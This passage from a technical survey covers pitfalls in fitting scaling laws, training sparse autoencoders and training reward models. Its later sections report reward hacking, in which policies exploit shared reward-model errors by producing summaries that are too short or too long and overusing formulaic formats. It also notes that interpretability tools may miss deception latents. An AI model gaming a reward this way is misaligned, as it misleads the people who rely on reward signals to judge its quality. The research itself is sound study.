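The extra loss term pushes dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Anthropic found that it left very few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the compute.

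A month later Anthropic reported a bug. At the start of training, its code had marked every latent as dead, so the extra term had acted on all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, so a team watching the loss would have had no reason to look for it. Some of the method's early success may therefore have come from applying the term to every latent early in training, rather than from reviving dead ones.

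*A note on ghost grads* describes a different mistake in a couple of independent implementations. The dead latents' output alone should match the residual, but these implementations also added the decoder's constant offset. The reconstruction x̂ already includes that offset, so they counted it twice.

Anthropic soon dropped ghost gradients. By February the team had found that they helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones. In March Anthropic wrote that, after bug fixes and other changes to its training, several earlier techniques no longer gave a meaningful improvement. It also added notes to its two posts on ghost gradients saying its views had changed. The training recipe it published in April uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling, an older method that resets dead latents. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and neither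 method had lowered the loss.

The April recipe starts with no sparsity penalty and raises it over the first 5% of training, which presumably gives latents time to find a useful direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later version that raises the penalty throughout training. It also sets the starting offsets b_i so that each latent fires at a chosen rate (1% of the time in an SAE with a million latents). A second, small penalty applies to latents that don't fire. Like ghost gradients, this penalty gives silent latents a nonzero gradient, but it needs no list of dead latents, so the marking bug could not recur. The team found this penalty extremely helpful, though it had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

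Percentages of dead latents are hard to compare across recipes because the definition of "dead" varies. A latent counts as dead after 10 million samples without firing in the April recipe, but after 2 million tokens in the January one. A latent that fires once every 5 million tokens would be dead by the January definition and alive by the April one.

### Checking that a fit has converged

The easiest check for a scaling law is to multiply the fitting loss by a large number, such as the number of training runs, and fit again. The minimum stays in the same place, so if the parameters change noticeably, at least one of the two fits stopped too early. Fitting again with stricter tolerances is another way to check this.

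Rescaling the parameters helps when they differ greatly in size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) divides each input variable by its geometric mean and fits the logarithms of positive parameters. It also runs the optimizer from many random starting points and discards the runs that fail to converge. A filter that relies on the optimizer's own message to judge convergence will keep every run that stopped early with a success message.

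Restarts are more informative if the researcher looks at all the results, not just the best one. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so if two restarts give clearly different weights, at least one of them stopped early. For a scaling law, disagreement could also mean that the loss has several local minima. Basin-hopping deals with local minima by jumping randomly from a solution and rerunning the optimizer. In one example from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), basin-hopping reached a low loss with far fewer L-BFGS runs than random restarts did.

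A second solver can catch errors that all restarts of the first one share. *Skaling* (2026) compared L-BFGS and basin-hopping with CMA-ES, which samples many candidate solutions and moves toward the better ones without using slopes. Both reached equally good fits, but L-BFGS needed careful tuning. *Skaling* also warns that optimizers tend to stop early on the flat loss surfaces of scaling laws, especially when they estimate slopes from small differences instead of computing them exactly. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) notes that L-BFGS uses such estimates by default. In its comparison on three datasets, many optimizers reached similar solutions, and the settings that gave different ones followed no evident pattern.

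Comparing two solvers tests convergence only if both minimize the same loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* compared L-BFGS on the Huber loss with a second solver on squared error. The average Huber loss was similar on the fitted runs (0.8 and 0.9, in units of 10⁻⁵) but differed more on one set of held-out runs (9.0 and 10.6). The gap could come from the solver or from the change of objective.

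A residual plot shows the difference between the predicted and observed loss for each run. If the formula is right and the fit has converged, the residuals scatter around zero. When Besiroglu's team plotted the published Chinchilla fit, the residuals were clearly off center. With the unrounded β, most of the visible difference from the refit disappeared. The plot revealed the rounding error but gave little sign of the early stop, even though the early stop led to a recommendation of 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

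## Fits whose best solution is the wrong answer

An optimizer that converges perfectly finds the solution with the lowest loss. If the loss, or a shortcut built into the fit, favors something other than the truth, that solution is wrong, and stricter tolerances or more restarts only bring the fit closer to it. Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so researchers study these failures mostly on data they generate themselves.

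### A parabola with its minimum in the wrong place

The Chinchilla paper also offers a simpler way to plan a training run, known as Approach 2, which never fits the five-parameter formula:

1. Choose several computing budgets. For each budget C, train models of different sizes N, each on as many tokens D as the budget allows (C = 6ND).
2. For each budget, plot the final loss against log N and fit a parabola. Its lowest point is the estimated best size for that budget.
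3. Plot the logarithm of the best size against log C and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the scaling exponent, and the intercept sets its height.

Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the users of Approach 2. It appeals partly because the parabolas and straight line it fits have exact least-squares solutions, so there is no optimizer that could stop early.

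The trouble is that the true curve isn't a parabola. Let N* be the true best size for a budget and w the natural logarithm of N/N*. With compute fixed, doubling N halves D, so the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the model-size and data terms at the best size. The curve is flat at w = 0, which requires αP = βQ. Call this shared value K. Writing the exponentials as power series gives

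L = constant + K · [ (α + β)/2 · w² + (β² − α²)/6 · w³ + … ]

The w² term is a parabola with its minimum in the right place. The w³ term makes the curve steeper on one side, and it is zero only if α = β. In the published Chinchilla formula α is larger than β, so the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. Because a parabola is symmetric, least squares shifts it toward the flatter side, which puts its minimum at too large a model.

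For 15 evenly spaced values of w between −h and h, the minimum moves by about

0.114 · (α − β) · h²

This expression does not contain K, the only quantity that varies with the computing budget. The minimum therefore moves by the same amount at every budget, and every estimate of the best size is too large by the same factor. A constant factor adds a constant to the logarithm, so the line in step 3 moves up without changing slope. The exponent is still correct, and the whole error is in the intercept.

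Czech's team confirmed this with noise-free losses computed from the Chinchilla formula, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations and, for each budget, 15 models from 1/16 to 16 times the true best size. With h = ln 16, or 2.77, the expression above predicts a shift of 0.052, or about 5% too few tokens. The fitted exponent for tokens was 0.548387, correct to six digits. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, an earlier web version of their study gives a true optimum of 4.04 trillion tokens and an Approach 2 estimate of 3.83 trillion, which is 5.1% too low.

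The study also reports a 4.1% error. This is the relative error of the intercept, a base-10 logarithm that came out as −0.578 instead of −0.555, not the error in tokens. Percentage errors in a logarithm mean little because they depend on the units. If the team had counted tokens in billions, the true intercept would have been −9.555 and the same mistake would have been an error of 0.24%. One passage in the paper gives 4.1% as the error in the estimates themselves, but the error calculated from the token counts is 5.1%.

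A 5% error in tokens wastes less than 0.1% of the compute here, because the loss is nearly flat around the best size. By the same power series, the wasted fraction is about (α + β)w²/2 for a shift of w. Most real experiments also use narrower grids, where the error in tokens is 1% to 3%. The bias matters more when α and β are far apart, as they often are for models that handle images or sound as well as text. With α three times β, the widest grid gave 23% too few tokens.

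### Grids that miss the optimum

The simulation also had the advantage of centering every grid exactly on the best size, whereas in real experiments a team has to guess where to put the grid. To isolate the effect of a bad guess, Czech and colleagues set α equal to β, which removes the asymmetry, and centered every grid at three times the best number of tokens. Approach 2 overestimated the best number of tokens by 1.5% with the widest grid and by 4.0% with the narrowest, which spans half to twice its center.

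Narrowing the grid is the obvious way to reduce the asymmetry error, but it makes this error worse because the narrow grid doesn't reach the optimum. Its data run from 1.5 to 6 times the best number of tokens, so the location of the minimum has to be extrapolated from the parabola.

If the center is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is still correct. If the offset changes with the budget, the line in step 3 tilts, so the exponent is wrong and the error grows the further you extrapolate. The team let the center drift from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimum at the largest. With the narrowest grid, the estimate for 10²⁴ operations was 12% too high for the Chinchilla formula and 35% too high for the formula with the larger gap between α and β. Two biases can also cancel by chance. A constant threefold offset with the widest grid gave an error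 of only 0.24% for the Chinchilla formula.

Czech and colleagues then used real data from Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open models. They read the training runs off a published plot and repeated Meta's Approach 2 fit. Their exponent of 0.5368 matches the 0.537 in Meta's paper, so the recovered data are probably accurate. They also fitted the five-parameter formula directly to the same runs. For the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the optimal token count from Approach 2 was about 60% higher than the one from the direct fit. If the direct fit is right, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

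Asymmetry explains very little of this. The exponents α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3, and a simulation with the same exponents and a deliberate threefold drift showed only 0.2% waste. When the team removed points far to one side of a curve's minimum, along with whole budgets whose curves were almost flat, Approach 2 gave nearly the same answer as the direct fit had given on the full data. The placement of the training runs was therefore the main problem, and the direct fit was less sensitive to it.

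The 60% gap is between two extrapolations, since nobody trained a second Llama at the other recommended size. Both the gap and the estimate of wasted compute assume that the Chinchilla formula holds at that scale.

### Variable projection

Direct fits have problems too, as the early stop in the Chinchilla paper showed. Czech's team avoids most of these with variable projection. For fixed α and β, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known for every training run, so the formula is linear in the other three parameters, and least squares finds the best E, A and B in a single step. The program tries a 32 × 32 grid of α and β values, solves for E, A and B at each point, and refines the best pair with a local search.

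Searching over two parameters instead of five also makes the optimizer less likely to stop before it converges. In one example, the curvature of the five-parameter loss differed by a factor of 3.5 × 10¹¹ between its steepest and flattest directions. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B, so an optimizer can easily stop before those two parameters converge. For α and β alone, the factor was about 11. On noise-free data, variable projection recovered all five parameters almost exactly.

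The gain from variable projection is smaller on noisy data. The team simulated 9,216 experiments with off-center grids and a large gap between α and β. The worst error in the exponent for model size was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for a direct fit that used the Chinchilla paper's formulation and many starting points, and 34% for variable projection. Typical errors were about the same for the direct fit and variable projection, so a careful direct fit is nearly as good.

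Variable projection also restricts the researcher to one objective. As Mlodozeniec and Frei describe it, the method minimizes squared error on the untransformed loss. The Chinchilla paper instead used the Huber loss on logarithms, for which the single-step solution doesn't work. The choice of objective affects the answer somewhat. For 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size at 0.567 from the raw losses and 0.557 from their logarithms. Both fits converged, and the results don't show which objective is right.

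### Good reconstructions without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations to show that a low loss doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the model's own features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the known features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data.

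The team compared four designs that differ in how they keep the code sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so some activations keep more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.

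When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8, where 1 means identical). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the more realistic setting, where these three designs recovered 7–9% of the features, the most common feature occurred in about 1 of 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%. Almost all of the features that the SAEs found were among the most common, so an SAE may well miss a rare behavior.

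TopK found the features almost perfectly when they were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs must have failed because of their objectives or because training got stuck. Korznikov and colleagues suspect the objectives, since a looser limit on active latents leaves more room for alternative solutions. But they don't report the loss of a correct SAE, so we can't tell whether the wrong solutions had lower loss. Both losses can be calculated in examples with only two features.

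### Feature absorption

Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The features are perpendicular directions of length 1. Whenever the "short" feature is present, the "starts with S" feature is too. A correct SAE has a latent for each feature, so the word "short" activates both latents, and the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.

The penalty is lower if the "starts with S" latent stays off for the word "short" and the "short" latent's direction becomes the sum of both features. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent is active and the penalty is 1.

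Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss. Let δ run from 0 for the correct SAE to 1 for full absorption. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average penalty is

p_both · (2 − δ) + p_parent

where p_both is the probability that both features are present and p_parent the probability that only the general one is. If 5% of activations contain both and 20% only the general feature, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The optimizer therefore moves toward absorption however small the weight on the penalty is.

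In the proof, the decoder's directions can grow longer, which most SAEs don't allow. With a direction of length 1, the "short" latent would need a value of √2 instead of 1, and the penalty under full absorption would be 0.27, still less than 0.30.

The team then trained small SAEs on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. It did not absorb the two independent features.

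The same thing happens in language models. In one of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a latent appeared to activate on words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Switching that latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The "short" latent was therefore representing this word's first letter in place of the general latent.

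Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts a case only if a single latent clearly takes over and the general latent does not activate at all.

Researchers name a latent by reading passages that activate it, so those passages can't show them where it wrongly fails to activate. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on one kind of lie because a more specific latent has absorbed it. Adding latents doesn't help, since wider SAEs showed more absorption.

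### Feature hedging

A narrow SAE has the opposite problem, because it has too few latents to give every feature its own. Suppose that 30% of activations contain an "animal" feature alone, 10% contain "animal" and "dog" together, and the SAE has a single latent. Ideally the latent would represent "animal" and ignore "dog". Let θ be the angle by which it tilts from "animal" toward "dog". If the same direction serves as encoder and decoder, the average squared error is

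0.3 · sin²θ + 0.1 · (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error on activations with "animal" alone, and the second is the error when both features are present. The total error is 0.100 with no tilt and falls to a minimum of 0.070 at about 17°, so the latent with the lowest reconstruction error mixes some "dog" into "animal". Swapping the two probabilities raises the best tilt to 40°, which is almost an equal mixture.

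Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, calculated loss curves for these probabilities and found that a sparsity penalty didn't move the minimum. The "dog" feature never occurs without "animal", so mixing "dog" into the latent doesn't make it activate more often. A strong enough penalty can prevent hedging when the features are only weakly correlated and can each occur alone. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the other feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

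Researchers tested for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old latent had included a component of a missing feature, that component should shrink once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones, compared with SAEs trained equally long without extra latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even at 65,536.

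Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both. The Matryoshka design has the same trade-off. Its small inner groups have to reconstruct activations on their own, which discourages absorption, but each group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so hedging increases.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In an invented example, 30% of activations contain only a "French" feature, 10% contain only "poetry" and 20% contain both. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the correct directions, it has to leave out one feature whenever both are present. The squared error is 1 for those 20% of activations, so the average is 0.20.

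Tilting the "poetry" latent 38° toward "French" makes it fit activations with both features almost perfectly, with an error of 0.03, but raises the error for "poetry" alone from 0 to 0.38. The average error still falls to 0.044. If the SAE could use two latents at once, the correct directions would have no error, so tilting would not help.

Setting an SAE's L0, the average number of active latents, too low can make it learn the wrong features, though researchers often treat L0 as a free choice. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this on data generated from five features, with two active on average and one positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the correlated feature. This second SAE started at the correct solution and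 training moved it away, which is direct evidence that the objective caused the error, not a poor starting point.

A larger example had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features had 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, and the correct SAE would score worse on such a plot. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents were still correct.

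Mixed latents can be detected without knowing the true features. In a correct SAE, most latent directions should barely overlap with a typical activation, because most features are absent from it. If the latents are mixtures, the overlaps are larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turned this difference into a score that was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on a few latents worked best at the same L0 that was selected using the score. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The evidence for real models is indirect, because nobody knows how many features are active in them.

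### How far artificial data resemble real activations

All these tests assume that a model's features are directions that add up, but they differ in what else they include. In Korznikov's test, features occur independently, while real concepts come in hierarchies and clusters. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this makes their test easier than the real task, so real SAEs should do even worse.

Their test may be harder in another respect, because it packs 3,200 random directions into only 100 dimensions. The cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbor averages roughly 0.36, so similar features are easy to confuse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which lowers this average to about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If this is roughly right, a recovery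 rate of 7–9% is weak evidence of how many features an SAE finds in a real model.

*SynthSAEBench* also adds much of the missing structure. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child feature can occur only with its parent, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" cannot occur together. Other features are correlated, and some are far more common than others. No design the team tested recovered the features perfectly.

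The results reproduce several patterns from real models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstructions, for example. The opposite happened with Matching Pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is still missing. It improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. (*SynthSAEBench* data can also test the scores that researchers use to rank SAEs, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).)

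Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is convincing for hedging and absorption, because they need only correlated or nested features and signs of both have appeared in Gemma-2-2B. It is weaker for any particular recovery rate, which depends on how densely the designers packed the features and how rarely they made them fire. A good result would be even weaker evidence about real models, because real activations may contain structure that isn't a sum of directions.

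## Different training runs that fit equally well and disagree

When a fit is underspecified, the seed determines which of the equally good solutions a run reaches. In an invented example, a reward model scores an answer by its correctness c and its politeness p, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = a·c + (4 − a)·p

A reward model gives an answer a points for being correct and 4 − a points for being polite. In every training comparison, the preferred answer is both correct and polite and the other is neither, so their rewards differ by 4 and the loss is the same for every value of a. The model rewards only correctness if training ends at a = 4 and only politeness if it ends at a = 0. Both versions rank every held-out pair of this kind correctly. But if one answer is correct and rude and the other is wrong and polite, the two versions prefer opposite answers, each with 98% confidence.

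A single run can't reveal this disagreement, because its loss and test score look the same whichever solution it reaches. A researcher can detect it by training again with a different seed, then comparing the two models on new inputs or comparing what they learned. (Scaling curves that fit small runs equally well can likewise give different forecasts for large ones.) But runs can agree and still be wrong. Feature absorption lowers a sparse autoencoder's loss whatever the seed, so every run could make the same mistake.

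### Matching latents between runs

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs the latents of different runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

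Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each were trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights, but shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

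The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. Pythia's activations have 768 dimensions, and among 32,768 random directions in that space, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports the similarity of two random dictionaries next to its own results so that readers can see this baseline. (A dictionary is an SAE's full set of directions.)

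Latents without a partner can still be interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the latent would be active. Its nearest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have seen the legal latent.

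### Measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard score. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing π of two dictionaries with n latents each:

(1/n) · max over π of Σ |cos(a_i, b_π(i))|

The consistency score is 1 if the two runs found the same directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. They chose each design's settings to maximize this score, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical one. It also isn't directly comparable to the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, which is the share of latents above a threshold and comes from wider SAEs on a different part of the model.

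Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones, which the average doesn't show. Matched latents active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for those active at most 2.4 times per million. A latent for a rare behavior such as deception would probably be among the less consistent ones.

Low consistency can also have a harmless cause. On artificial data with 80 known features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with a similarity of only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same feature.

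Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured consistency for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the one in question. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The team also compared SAE designs with the same number of latents. (HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.)

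| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Someone choosing from this table by explained variance would pick one of the two least reproducible designs. The trade-off isn't strict, however. With more active latents, JumpReLU matched the explained variance of a TopK SAE (0.902) and had more stable latents, 60% against 50%. (Benchmark winners can depend on the seed too: several scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* favored a different SAE for each of three training seeds.)

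Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song's standard SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared latents and adds a test for collapsed latents, whose encoder and decoder directions barely align. A consistency score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which latents it includes.

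Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some latents fail to reappear because different runs represent the same region of activation space with different directions. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also occupied similar regions, but each region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so two of them would overlap considerably anyway.

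Many unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation. Switching off unstable latents reduced explained variance and worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare but dangerous behavior would hardly affect them even if it were important.

### More data after the scores level off

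Longer training makes SAEs more consistent, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training, then leveled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether more data helps once an SAE's usual scores have stopped improving. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. One of the scores, loss recovered, is 1 if the language model predicts text as well with the SAE's reconstructions as with its own activations, and 0 if it predicts no better than with the activations set to zero. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the reference SAEs scored only 0.007 higher on average than those trained on 5 million activations, and 0.002 higher than those trained on 25 or 50 million.

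The share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2.2% at 5 million to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For standard SAEs it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. More data kept making the latents more like the reference's after the reconstruction score had almost leveled off. A team that stopped training at that point would have had no sign that most of its latents were still changing.

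The 28.9% should be compared with the overlap between two SAEs that both saw 500 million activations and differed only in seed. If such a pair shared only 40% of its latents, most of the remaining gap would come from the seed, and more data could not close it. The figures may also be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the three matched pairs that the study prints as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2. Those SAEs all started from one seed, which may partly explain another team's success in matching latents between layers.

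Ghosh and colleagues also prove when two SAEs trained on different amounts of data must learn the same features. Both need the same objective, enough data and an optimizer that gets close to the best solution. That solution must also be unique apart from the order of its latents, a condition that more data can't ensure.

### Which claims need a unique dictionary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, two dictionaries can both be useful even if they divide the space differently.

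A result from a single SAE is convincing when a researcher can test it directly. If switching off a latent reliably stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, the effect is real even if no other SAE contains that latent. The same goes for a classifier built on latents that works on new data. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration, but they want consistency across runs to be measured for claims about causes and for safety verification.

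Some claims need a unique dictionary, or at least one that other runs reproduce. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope of listing every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify that it "will never lie". That requires a complete list, but a single SAE misses interpretable latents that other seeds find. For the same reason, failing to find a deception latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. A claim that a model computes an answer by combining three particular features also requires that those features aren't just one run's way of dividing up the space.

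Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds together with the reconstruction loss. They note that combining several runs makes results more robust but takes more compute. Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

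### Constants that change no preference

The constant that a reward model's loss leaves free can differ from prompt to prompt. Take any function C of the prompt x and add C(x) to the reward of every answer to that prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted preference between answers a and b is then

σ((r_a + C(x)) − (r_b + C(x))) = σ(r_a − r_b)

The constant cancels, even if it is 10 for one prompt and −3 for another. It also makes no difference to the policy. If π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, its expected reward becomes

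Σ π(y|x)·(r(x,y) + C(x)) = Σ π(y|x)·r(x,y) + C(x)

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Two reward models can therefore give the same answer very different scores and still agree on every preference.

A constant added to all of a reward model's outputs can matter when someone combines several models into an ensemble. Suppose one model gives two answers rewards of 1 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. A cautious ensemble that takes the lower reward for each answer scores both at 1. Adding 10 to both of the second model's rewards changes the ensemble's scores to 1 and 3, the same as the first model's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps the constant close to the same value in every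 model.

### Reward models that diverge on new responses

The same Google study showed that reward models can also disagree about preferences. The team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so held-out accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one over another.

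The team then used each model for best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, on both Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses clearly lower rewards than the model that had picked them did, which suggests that the models were not just choosing between almost equally good responses. The gap remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

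Reward models from the same pretraining run as the model that selected the responses scored those responses higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how much reward models can disagree while fitting the preference data equally well. Training a policy against one of the reward models made them disagree further, because the policy moved toward responses that this model overrated.

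Ensembles of five reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors to get a high score. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked best, but even they did not prevent it. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants also overused formulaic answer formats. All the members of the ensemble made the same errors in these cases, so averaging their scores could not remove the errors.

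### Variance in scores and in preferences

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, separated harmless constants from real disagreement. They scored the responses in RewardBench with ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. For each prompt they computed the variance across the ten models twice, first for the preferred response's reward and then for the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. A constant added to both rewards affects only the first variance. These are the averages, for rewards on a scale from 1 to 20:

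| Test set | Variance of the reward | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the ten models' rewards for the two responses varied independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the difference between the rewards would be about twice the variance of a single reward. It is much smaller than that on every test set, so most of the variation is common to both responses and doesn't change which one a model prefers. On reasoning, almost all of the variation is common to both. On chat and safety, the models do disagree about how much better one response is, although the variance alone doesn't show how often they would prefer a different response.

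The ten models were probably not fully independent. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a companion paper by the same three researchers, describes an ensemble with the same median variance on chat, 3.81, which suggests that it is the same ensemble. The researchers trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze everything except its last layer, and attached nine more last layers. The ten models in that ensemble therefore share the same activations and differ only in the 2,048 weights of their last layers.

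Some of the measured variance may come from unfinished training. The last layers trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimizer, a version of Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight could move much more than 0.02, which is about the size of the random starting weights commonly used in a layer this wide. More training might have brought the ten models closer together. Pretraining each model separately might have made them disagree more.

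### Errors that an ensemble shares

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking if their members are unbiased, and warns that members fine-tuned from one base model may share errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging can remove. Write the error of reward model j as c + u_j, where c is common to all J models and the u_j are independent with equal variance. Then

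variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

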